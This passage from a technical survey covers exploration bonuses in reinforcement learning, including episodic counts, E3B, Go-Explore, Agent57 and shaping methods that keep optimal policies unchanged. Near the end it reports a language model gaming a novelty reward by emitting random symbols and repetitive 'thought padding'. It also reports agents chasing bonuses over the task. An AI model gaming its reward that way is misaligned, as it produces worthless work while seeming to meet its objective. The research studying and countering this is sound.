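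Moving objects can also hold an agent's attention, as cars did in Freeway and enemies did in Montezuma's Revenge. Tang and colleagues then examined the SimHash codes computed from BASS features in Montezuma's Revenge. The codes clearly separated screens with enemies in different places but put little emphasis on differences between rooms, which matter more for exploration.

Doors can mislead the counts even though they matter to the task. Henaff and colleagues tested NovelD with the map of symbols as its code. It worked in a six-room level where the doors started open, but failed when they started closed. Opening a door changes a symbol on the map, so every position the agent has already visited gets a new code and earns a bonus again. With five doors, each position could have up to 32 codes.

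Going back through old rooms wastes time after opening a door in the closed-door level, but the task may require it after picking up a key. Both events change only a small part of the screen, so appearance alone is not enough to determine which of them should make old rooms count as new.

### Counting within one episode

Many environments generate a new level for every episode, which can make counts kept over all of training misleading. If states are identified by the full screen, equivalent situations in different levels have separate counts, so every level looks new. If states are identified by the agent's position, unrelated places on different maps share a count.

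An episodic count, Nₑ(s), encourages the agent to explore each new map but not to walk back and forth within it.

Three methods for such environments, RIDE, AGAC and NovelD, use an episodic count as one part of a more complicated bonus. RIDE divides the change in learned features from one step to the next by √Nₑ. NovelD multiplies its RND term by 1 on the first visit in an episode and by 0 afterwards. Their designers treated the episodic count as a secondary detail. When Henaff and colleagues removed it, all three methods failed to learn on a MiniGrid task. In further MiniGrid tests, they either failed or learned much more slowly.

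Resetting the count each episode does not help if every screen is unique. Each state then has an episodic count of one, so the bonus is the same everywhere. This is why the time counter in MiniHack made NovelD fail.

### E3B and action-prediction features

E3B (Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses), the method that Henaff and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the episodic count with an elliptical bonus like the one for linear models. It needs no discrete codes:

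b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = λI + Σᵢ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

Here φ(s) is a vector of learned features, and the sum covers only the earlier steps of the current episode. The bonus has no square root, so when each state has its own coordinate, it equals 1/(Nₑ + λ), where Nₑ is the number of earlier visits to the state in that episode. With λ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the bonuses for the first three visits are 10, 0.91 and 0.48. In this special case, E3B comes close to rewarding only first visits, as NovelD does.

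The matrix C also reduces the effect of noisy features. If a single feature fluctuates randomly throughout an episode, its entry in C grows, and after t steps the feature adds only about 1/t to the bonus. In a code made from exact feature values, the same fluctuation would make every state unique. But many noisy features together can still dominate the bonus. A hundred independent ones add about 0.1 after 1,000 steps, and much more in the first hundred or so.

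E3B therefore also needs features that leave out most of the noise. It learns them with an inverse dynamics model, a network g that guesses the agent's action a from the features before and after it. Training minimises

−log p(a | g(φ(s), φ(s′)))

To predict that the agent moved left, the network needs the positions of the walls in both images, but not the leaves on a tree or the time on a clock. Representing those details in φ doesn't lower the training loss. ICM had already used such features for its prediction bonus.

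Henaff and colleagues compared E3B with several other methods on the 16 MiniHack tasks, using five runs of 50 million steps each. E3B performed best overall by a clear margin. NovelD with position codes did very well on the nine navigation tasks and failed on all seven that require using objects, while NovelD with message codes showed the opposite pattern. E3B did well on both groups using the full observation as input.

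Performance fell significantly when Henaff and colleagues replaced the learned features with features from a fixed random network or from the agent's own policy network. It also fell when they kept the learned features but stopped resetting C at the start of each episode.

### What predicting actions leaves out and lets in

Features trained to predict the agent's actions keep whatever reveals the action, even if the action has no lasting effect. In the full version of the MiniHack object tasks, the agent has 78 actions, many of which only print a message. For instance, trying to pay without a shopkeeper present prints a message about the missing shopkeeper, and fighting with no enemy nearby prints "You attack thin air."

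With all 78 actions available, no method, including E3B, solved these tasks. Agents using E3B or NovelD's message codes learned to try one useless action after another, because each new message earned a bonus. Henaff and colleagues suspect that E3B's features preserved the messages because the messages identify the action so well.

In the main E3B experiments, the agent could only move and take a few useful actions, such as picking up, wearing and zapping objects. E3B's results on these seven tasks therefore relied on hand-picked actions, though not on hand-picked features. The paper describes finding a bonus or a set of features that avoids this failure as an important problem for future work.

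Features trained by action prediction can also leave out information the task needs. Suppose a switch opens a door ten steps later. The loss only involves consecutive states, and the open door doesn't help the network predict the agent's last action. If the features leave the door out, states that differ only in whether it is open share a count, and the bonus cannot encourage the agent to explore the consequences of pressing the switch.

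### Codes that drift during training

Learned features change as training continues, which can make old states look new. Suppose the agent has visited a state 10,000 times, so its bonus is 0.01 times the coefficient β. If one bit of its hash code flips and the new code has never occurred, the next visit receives the full β, a hundred times as much. If the code changes to an unused one after every 100 visits, the bonus averages about 0.19β for as long as training continues. These changes can also merge two states if the new code already belongs to another state with a high count.

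Tang and colleagues need learned codes that stay the same for a given screen over time but differ between screens that look alike, and these requirements conflict. They make the codes more stable by training the network less often and reducing the codes to 64 bits. But shorter codes merge more screens, and a network trained less often takes longer to represent a new room properly.

Re-encoding every past screen after each change to the network would keep the table consistent, but after 50 million steps that would mean storing 50 million screens and re-encoding all of them each time. Lobel and colleagues' coin-flip method does something similar on a smaller scale by continuing to train on stored visits.

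Drift affects episodic bonuses much less, because their history covers only one episode. E3B updates its features between episodes, so all the vectors in C come from the same version of the network. The size of the bonus still changes over training. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) analysed a method that combines E3B with NovelD. It found that the episodic part of the bonus fell while the features were settling, rose as the agent learned to collect it, and fell again once the agent began to find the task reward.

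The features of a fixed random network cannot drift, and E3B worked better with them than with learned features in Montezuma's Revenge. On MiniHack, however, E3B performed significantly worse with them. Drift isn't always harmful, since PixelCNN's lasting bonuses for familiar rooms helped the agent explore.

### Whole-training against episodic counts

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) mainly wanted to find out when an episodic count is better than a global one, which is kept over the whole of training. They used MiniHack levels and codes that contained either the agent's position or the text message. The global bonus was 1/√N, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a code in an episode and 0 afterwards. They also multiplied the two into a combined bonus.

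MultiRoom is a series of six rooms with walls of lava, which end the episode if the agent touches them. In Corridors the agent must find its way out through a network of passages, and in KeyRoom it needs a key to reach the exit. Without a bonus, the agents earned almost nothing. The average rewards over five runs were:

| Task | Number of different maps | Code | Whole-training | Episodic | Combined |
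|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Position | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Position | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| MultiRoom | 5 | Position | 0.23 | 0.98 | – |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Position | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Position | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | 1 | Position | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| KeyRoom | Unlimited | Message | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Message | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

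With position codes, ten different maps were enough to make the whole-training count almost useless. The episodic count worked well however many maps there were, with average rewards between 0.78 and 0.98.

The Corridors result shows the drawback of resetting visit counts every episode. Suppose there are ten corridors, only one has a reward at the end, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. Every corridor offers the same episodic bonus, so an agent that learns to walk down one has no reason to try another, and the chance that it chose the right one is 1/10. If counts are instead kept throughout training, the bonus in each corridor gradually runs out as the agent revisits it, which leads the agent to try the next.

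Which bonus scores higher also depends on the code. In MultiRoom with unlimited maps, the episodic bonus scored higher with position codes (0.87 against 0.00), but the whole-training bonus scored higher with message codes (0.99 against 0.59). In KeyRoom, neither bonus solved the task with position codes.

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu attribute this to whether the same codes are valuable on every map. A message that a door has opened is a sign of progress wherever it appears, so an agent that seeks out rare messages for a whole-training bonus will eventually find useful ones. But a position may be next to the exit on one map and worthless on another, and its whole-training bonus may have run out by the time it becomes valuable. An episodic bonus encourages the agent to visit every position on every map, which works only if the episode is long enough.

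This explanation can guide a designer who already knows which codes are valuable and how much their value varies, but it is harder to apply when a network learns the features. The combined bonus avoids having to choose between the two kinds of count, and it scored at least 0.83 on all four tasks tested. However, it still relied on hand-picked positions or messages.

### Combining bonuses without hand-picked features

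To remove that dependence, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu replaced the counts with E3B for the current episode and RND for all of training. They tested these bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which is the same in every episode, and on Habitat, a simulator that puts the agent in detailed 3D scans of real indoor spaces. In Habitat, they trained the agents on the bonus alone and then measured how much of each unfamiliar building the agents revealed.

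RND performed well in Montezuma's Revenge and poorly in Habitat, while E3B did the reverse. The product of the two bonuses nearly matched RND in Montezuma's Revenge, and in Habitat it did better than RND but worse than E3B. These results are averages over only three runs per method, but they agree with the pattern in the small MiniHack levels.

On the 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's or NovelD's significantly improved on E3B alone by two of the three measures of average performance. Adding the bonuses gave no meaningful improvement. A likely reason is that a whole-training bonus shrinks during training, while an episodic one resets each episode. Suppose the whole-training bonuses of two places have fallen to 0.01 and 0.001, and both places have an episodic bonus of 1. The sums, 1.01 and 1.001, are nearly equal, but the first product is ten times the second.

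### Newer tests with noise and hidden information

E3B's features are supposed to ignore noise that the agent doesn't control. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested E3B with noise that depends on the agent's actions. They added a random distractor to three MiniGrid tasks and ran each method five times, with bonuses as the agent's only reward. The success rates of RND, ICM and E3B all fell to near zero.

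CIG (Conditional Information Gain) and the older Plan2Explore kept succeeding. Both train several models to predict the next state and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. With enough data, the models learn the same average for a random distractor, so their disagreement about it disappears even though none can predict it. CIG also subtracts the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same sequence already account for, much as an episodic count discourages repeat visits.

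The test was unfavourable to E3B in other ways. All the agents learned from imagined sequences of about 15 steps, whereas E3B normally uses the history of a whole episode. Joseph and colleagues also kept E3B's published settings instead of tuning them. The results show that E3B can fail badly when the agent controls the noise, but they don't show how much of the failure comes from E3B's features.

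Another way to avoid rewarding noise is to reward improvement in prediction, since there is nothing to learn from pure noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* does this with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). In Montezuma's Revenge, its bonus gradually fell as exploration levelled off, and the agent steadily reached new states.

None of these remedies helps when the current observation leaves out something important. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) used a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent has to remember which moves worked. E3B's features came only from the current observation, so an agent that has discovered most of the path can get the same features in a cell as one that has discovered none of it.

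They gave the agents different kinds of network, trained each for 20 million steps and averaged the results over ten runs. With a reward only for reaching the end, the success rates were:

| Network | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 59% |

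E3B greatly improved the agents with RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, two newer kinds of memory network. It helped the agents with older GRU and LSTM networks only a little, and the agent without memory stopped succeeding at all. In this grid, E3B roughly counts positions within an episode. It can lead the agent to new cells, but only the agent's memory can record which moves were safe.

The benefit also depended on the task reward. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded the agent for each new step along the path, E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five networks with memory. RetNet, for example, fell from 75% to 61%. NovelD, which gives a bonus only for first visits, interfered much less, and it raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 67% to 82%.

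## When the agent pursues the bonus instead of the task

Even an agent with perfect counts can do badly at the task, because it maximises the sum of the task reward and the bonus, and the best policy for that sum may be a poor one for the task. The bonus for a state shrinks with every visit, so the distortion should fade. How long that takes depends on the bonus coefficient, the number of unfamiliar states and whether the agent can undo its earlier choices.

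### How much one state can pay

With an exact count, the n-th visit to a state earns a bonus of β/√n. The total over n visits is β times the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which lies between 2√(n + 1) − 2 and 2√n. For three values of β, the totals are:

| Visits | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 0.05 | Total, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 198.5 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998.5 | 99.9 | 20.0 |

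If the bonus on the nth visit to a state is β/√n and β is 1, then 10,000 visits to a single state earn the agent about as much as 199 task rewards of 1. With β = 0.05, the coefficient used in the 2016 DQN experiments, they earn it about as much as ten, and the accumulated bonus exceeds a one-off reward of 1 on the 115th visit. The total grows without limit as visits continue, even though the bonus on the 10,000th visit is only a hundredth of the first.

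Suppose an agent can either earn a task reward of r per step in familiar states or wait in an unfamiliar state and collect its bonus, which is β/√n on the nth visit. The best policy is to wait as long as β/√n is greater than r, which holds for the first (β/r)² visits. With r = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the agent waits for 25 steps and gives up 0.25 of task reward. With β = 1, it waits for 10,000 steps and gives up 100.

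The delay grows with the square of β, so doubling β quadruples it. The delay also grows with the number of distracting states. With β = 0.05, a thousand of them would occupy the agent for 25,000 steps. After that, the best policy for the sum of reward and bonus is to work on the task again.

With exact counts and a limited number of states, the bonus distorts the agent's behavior only temporarily. It can still do lasting damage if training ends before the distortion fades, or if the agent makes an irreversible choice while the bonus is large.

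### The alarm environment

Viteri and colleagues built their alarm environment around an irreversible choice. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent chooses between two permanent modes, inspection and play. It has three buttons, INSPECT, PLAY₀ and PLAY₁, and the first press sets the mode. Each observation is one of four labels, 0 to 3, which encode a digit and a colour. After startup, readings of the display alternate with readings of the alarm:

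| | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| First observation | Shows whether the alarm will ever ring, in a random colour | A random label that shows nothing about the alarm |
| Later display readings | Always 0 | 2 or 3 at random after PLAY₁, 0 or 1 at random after PLAY₀ |
| Alarm readings | 1 when the alarm rings, otherwise 0 | The same |

Inspection gives the agent everything it could learn in play mode and more, because the agent knows the rule that drives the display and could simulate its output with coin flips. An agent in play mode cannot recover the answer it skipped, because the bell could still ring after any period of silence. No matter how long the agent waits or how it uses its observations, its error is at least one half in some possible world, which is no better than guessing.

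The count bonus nevertheless favours play. Under the add-one pseudo-count, a label that has appeared N times earns 1/√(N + 1) when it appears again. A label that has appeared n times in total has therefore paid S(n) = 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n. The proof compares the best total possible with inspection and the worst total possible with one particular way of playing, over a horizon of H steps:

1. After inspection, at most two observations can differ from 0, the startup answer and the single ring. Each pays at most 1, and the zeros pay at most S(H). The total is at most 2√H + 2.
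2. An agent that always presses PLAY₁ sees 2 or 3 on about half the steps and 0 on nearly all the others. Its total is at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4, even if only one of the labels 2 and 3 ever appears.
3. For H = 64, the first limit is 18 and the second is about 18.3. The gap widens as H grows.

For every horizon of at least 64 steps, a policy with any chance of inspecting could therefore raise its expected total bonus by playing instead, so every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection. The number 64 comes from approximations in the proof, and the preference for play may begin at a shorter horizon. It can't hold at a horizon of one step, because every policy then earns exactly 1.

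With a typical mixture of labels, the difference is much larger than the proof requires. Over 10,000 steps, always pressing PLAY₁ earns about 337, while inspection earns about 200. Spreading visits over several labels earns more than repeating one, because the first few visits to each label earn high bonuses. The display is a kind of noisy television with very few pictures, so its bonus also declines, but more slowly than the bonus for the dark display.

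Extending the horizon to infinity doesn't correct the preference. The total after H steps lies between √H and 4√H for any policy, so as H grows, every policy's total goes to infinity and its average per step falls to zero. All policies therefore tie on both measures, and an agent that maximises either one might or might not inspect. At any long finite horizon, however, the totals differ, at roughly 3.4√H against 2√H.

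### What the alarm result covers

The alarm environment has no task reward, so the theorem shows only that the bonus favours a less informative policy. If there were a task reward, this preference could also make the agent do worse at the task. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for correctly stating, right after startup, whether the alarm will ring, and the two answers are equally likely. Inspection guarantees this reward, while guessing earns half of it on average. Over 10,000 steps, play earns about 137β more in bonuses than inspection, so if β is above about 0.004, the agent gets more total reward by skipping inspection and guessing.

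The theorem also concerns policies that maximise the bonus exactly. A learning agent may never find such a policy, and it may press INSPECT by chance during training and so obtain the answer, whatever its final policy does. Viteri and colleagues deliberately separate the question of how an agent learns from their own question, which is what an objective rewards when optimisation succeeds.

Viteri and colleagues' standard for a good explorer is also strict, because it requires a small error in every possible world. On average, an agent in play mode learns nearly as much as a good explorer. Their prior gives a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings, and each extra tick of delay is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent readings, the probability of a later ring is only about 0.1%. The answer the agent skips matters most to someone who needs it early or who cares about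 alarms with very long delays.

A bonus for information gained about when the alarm will ring avoids this mistake. Inspection is then best at every finite horizon and with every discount factor below 1, and the random display gives no reward because the agent already knows how it works. But this bonus requires a list of possible worlds and an exact calculation of their probabilities, which an Atari agent doesn't have.

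### Agents that kept seeking novelty

Trained agents have behaved similarly: the Freeway agent watched traffic, and the MiniHack agents tried useless actions to get the messages. Better codes would have helped, but the agents were correctly maximising their rewards.

Most of the measured harm from exploration bonuses is in games that need little extra exploration. In some of these games, A3C lost half its score when researchers added a bonus. Ostrovski and colleagues say the bonus skews the rewards in such games. Their DQN agent learned more slowly or leveled off earlier in Q*bert and Zaxxon when they added the CTS bonus.

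"Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models" reports that agents with a bonus seemed never to stop exploring. Different runs of the same agent made progress at very different times in training, unlike runs of ordinary DQN. The PixelCNN bonus never quite disappears, so the argument that a bonus distorts the reward only temporarily doesn't apply to it.

Persistent exploration also has advantages, since an agent can make a late breakthrough only if it is still exploring. It is a problem when pursuing novelty leads the agent away from the task, and the size of the bonus doesn't indicate whether this is happening.

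### Detachment: when the bonus runs out too early

A bonus can also disappear while the agent still needs it. *Go-Explore* and its successor, *First return, then explore* (2020), call this detachment, meaning that the agent loses track of promising places to explore from.

Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors. It explores the first 50 cells of the left one, then finds the right one, where the bonuses are higher, and spends many episodes there. By then it has visited each of the 50 cells on the left 100 times, so they give a tenth of their original bonus. Cell 51 would give the full bonus, but the agent has never been there, and its value network may not predict any reward beyond cell 50, leaving the agent with no incentive to go back through the familiar cells and explore further.

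MBIE-EB avoids detachment. With a discount factor of 0.99, it gives the untried move at the end of the 50 cells an optimistic value of 100. That is still worth about 60 at the entrance, so the agent returns however little reward the cells in between give. Detachment therefore comes from giving bonuses only for states the agent has already reached, together with imperfect memory and planning. A 1/√N bonus with exact counts won't prevent it on its own.

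The same papers describe a second problem, derailment, in which the agent's exploration keeps it from returning to a promising state. If reaching the state takes 100 exact moves and the agent makes a wrong random move 5% of the time, it succeeds on 0.6% of attempts.

*Go-Explore* addresses both problems with an archive that stores each new cell along with a way to reach it. The agent starts exploring only after it has returned to a stored cell, which prevents derailment. Cells stay in the archive after their novelty has worn off, so the agent can still return to them and explore beyond them.

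According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), the final policy learns afterwards by imitating the best solution found. This training therefore gives it no incentive to keep looking for new places.

*First return, then explore* presents detachment and derailment as hypotheses about why earlier algorithms failed. Go-Explore's very high scores are consistent with these hypotheses, but the method also benefits from returning to earlier states deterministically, so we can't tell from the scores alone how often agents with a bonus suffer from detachment.

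### Rewards for longer and more varied reasoning

Language models can pursue variety in the same way. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to try several approaches within one answer, checking and revising its work. The full text so far never repeats, so they treated the last ten tokens as the state and measured exploration by counting the different ten-token sequences in an answer.

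Directly rewarding the number of distinct sequences failed. The number rose sharply at first, but then the model learned to write random permutations of characters and irrelevant mathematical symbols, and its accuracy dropped significantly. The count is easy to inflate this way because a thousand tokens of random characters contain close to the maximum number of distinct sequences, while a careful proof contains fewer because it restates its equations.

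Wang and colleagues therefore used two indirect incentives, which they call length-incentivised exploration (LIE). The first applies only to wrong answers:

length penalty = η × (target length − actual length), if the answer is wrong and shorter than the target

The target is the length of the original model's answer to the same question plus a fixed increment, and η is 0.3/9,000, so a wrong answer that is 900 tokens too short loses 0.03. The second incentive penalizes redundancy when a ten-token sequence appears more than ten times in one answer.

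The length incentive alone raised accuracy and the number of distinct sequences, but the share of sequences that were distinct fell steeply. The model was partly meeting the target with repetitive, low-value text, which Wang and colleagues call "thought padding". When they raised the increment to 8,000 tokens, the model got stuck in repetitive loops and its reasoning got worse. Training was stable with increments of 100 and 500. The redundancy penalty alone prevented repetition but left the answers short.

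The threshold for repetition also needed care. These are the average scores on five sets of maths problems, in percent, for a model with 4 billion parameters trained with a variant of GRPO:

| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| No LIE | 49.9 |
| LIE, penalty after 6 repetitions | 51.5 |
| LIE, penalty after 10 repetitions | 52.7 |
| LIE, penalty after 15 repetitions | 51.5 |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the strictest setting penalizes legitimate repetition, such as restating a variable, while the loosest lets the model pad its answers.

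With GSPO, a relative of GRPO that weights whole answers instead of single tokens, LIE raised the average from 49.4% to 53.8%. On three tests outside mathematics, the paper's table shows a rise from 66.1% to 67.6%, although the text reports a larger one. With plain GRPO, the average rose from 43.6% to 46.9%, but the score on the 2025 AIME competition fell from 18.7% to 16.4%.

The length incentive stops at the target, and the redundancy penalty ignores the first ten copies of any sequence. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the two incentives together are equivalent to maximising the number of different states. These limits may be part of why LIE works. The model earns little extra reward for producing ever more unusual text, so it has less incentive to write nonsense.

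MERCI guards against this danger by filtering out text that the model writes only to earn the bonus. Zhang and colleagues warn that a dense bonus can lead to "aimless exploration". In their tests, adding the bonus to every token separately instead of once per answer lowered mean accuracy to 39.3%, below the 40.5% of plain GRPO.

### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

Filters deal with particular kinds of unwanted behaviour, but the agent still optimises a mixture of the task reward and the bonus. Training several policies is one way to separate the two. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) trains a single network to represent many policies, each with a different balance between task reward and bonus. The network receives the balance as an input, so what it learns for one policy can help the others.

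If one of the policies has a bonus coefficient of zero, it is trained on the task reward alone, so the bonus doesn't change its optimal behaviour. This task policy can learn from the data that the exploratory policies collect in new places, and the designer can then use it without the others. However, it still has to learn well from data that other policies produced.

The bonus in Never Give Up (NGU) is episodic and depends on how close the current state is to its nearest neighbours among the agent's recent states. It uses features trained by action prediction, as E3B later did. Resetting the memory each episode encourages the agent to keep revisiting every part of the environment, which also counteracts detachment. This would be risky with only one policy, because the agent would never stop exploring to focus on the task. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that NGU doubled the performance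 of its base agent on the hard exploration games in a suite of 57 and kept very high scores on the rest.

NGU gathers the same amount of experience with each policy, however useful that policy is. With ten policies, a game that needs no exploration would still get nine tenths of its data from policies that seek novelty. *Agent57* (2020) fixes this by treating the choice of policy as a bandit problem. Each arm is a policy with its own exploration rate and discount factor, and the agent spends more time on the arms that prove useful in the current game. Agent57 exceeded the standard human benchmark on all 57 games.

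Agent57 adjusts the amount of exploration to each game, which is a better answer to the uneven Atari results than searching for one coefficient that suits every game. We can't tell from its scores how much the counts contributed, because Agent57 also adapts how far ahead each policy looks.

### Requiring that the task reward not suffer

Another approach still trains the main policy on the bonus, but under a constraint. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) introduces EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), which trains a mixed policy on the task reward plus the bonus and a second policy on the task reward alone. The constraint requires the mixed policy to earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy.

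EIPO enforces this with a multiplier α, which sets the price of falling short. Let J be the expected task reward and B the expected bonus:

objective = (1 + α) J(mixed policy) + B(mixed policy) − α J(task-only policy)

The mixed policy is trained to maximize this, while the task-only policy is trained to minimize it by earning more task reward. If α is 9, the task reward has ten times its usual weight for the mixed policy, which is like dividing β by ten. α should rise when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy and fall when it earns more.

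EIPO alternates between two training stages. In the first, the task-only policy acts and the mixed policy learns from the data. In the second, the mixed policy acts and the task-only policy learns, so the task-only policy can use what the mixed policy finds while pursuing the bonus. EIPO updates α at the end of each first stage.

If the constraint holds exactly and the task-only policy is optimal, the mixed policy is also optimal for the task, and the bonus only affects which optimal policy the agent learns. But during training, the mixed policy is compared with whatever the task-only policy has learned so far. When neither policy has found any reward, both score zero, so the constraint is met and the bonus can guide exploration. This is useful in a game like Montezuma's Revenge. The constraint doesn't help in the alarm environment, because every policy there has a task reward of zero and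 skipping inspection doesn't violate it.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A third approach changes the bonus so that it can't affect which policies are optimal. It builds on potential-based shaping, an older technique in which the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of an episode. In the discounted sum of the extra rewards, all the Φ terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state. The agent cannot change that amount, so the extra rewards don't change the ranking of policies. A count-based bonus doesn't have this form, because it depends on the whole history of visits.

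Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the idea to such bonuses with a method called PBIM (Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation). As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains it, the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program takes them all back. For an episode of N steps with bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on, the last payment is

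−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two of three steps, the last payment is −1.79. The discounted total is 1 + 0.45 − 1.45 = 0. (The 2025 paper prints each exponent one higher, which would take back slightly too much unless it numbers the steps differently.)

The method requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. The program can therefore compute a bonus from the visits so far, but it can't use the episode's outcome to award a bonus for an earlier step.

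PBIM gives the strongest guarantee of the three approaches because it keeps the set of optimal policies exactly the same without a second policy or multiplier. However, an agent that foresees the final deduction gains nothing from novelty, so the bonus can help only while the agent is still learning, presumably because early bonuses influence its behaviour before it has learned to expect the deduction. In the alarm environment, every policy would end with a total of zero, so the agent would no longer prefer play but would have no reason to inspect either.

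In long episodes, the final deduction can become very large. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a deduction of 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. A normalised version of PBIM subtracts an estimate of the average bonus from each bonus before the last. The adjusted bonuses then partly offset each other, which should keep the final deduction smaller.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, 2024) generalises PBIM to a wider family called Generalized Reward Matching, which includes every potential-based shaping function. In tests on MiniGrid's DoorKey task and Cliff Walking, a small grid problem, both methods kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training. Both tasks are much shorter than an Atari game, where the final deduction would be hardest to manage.
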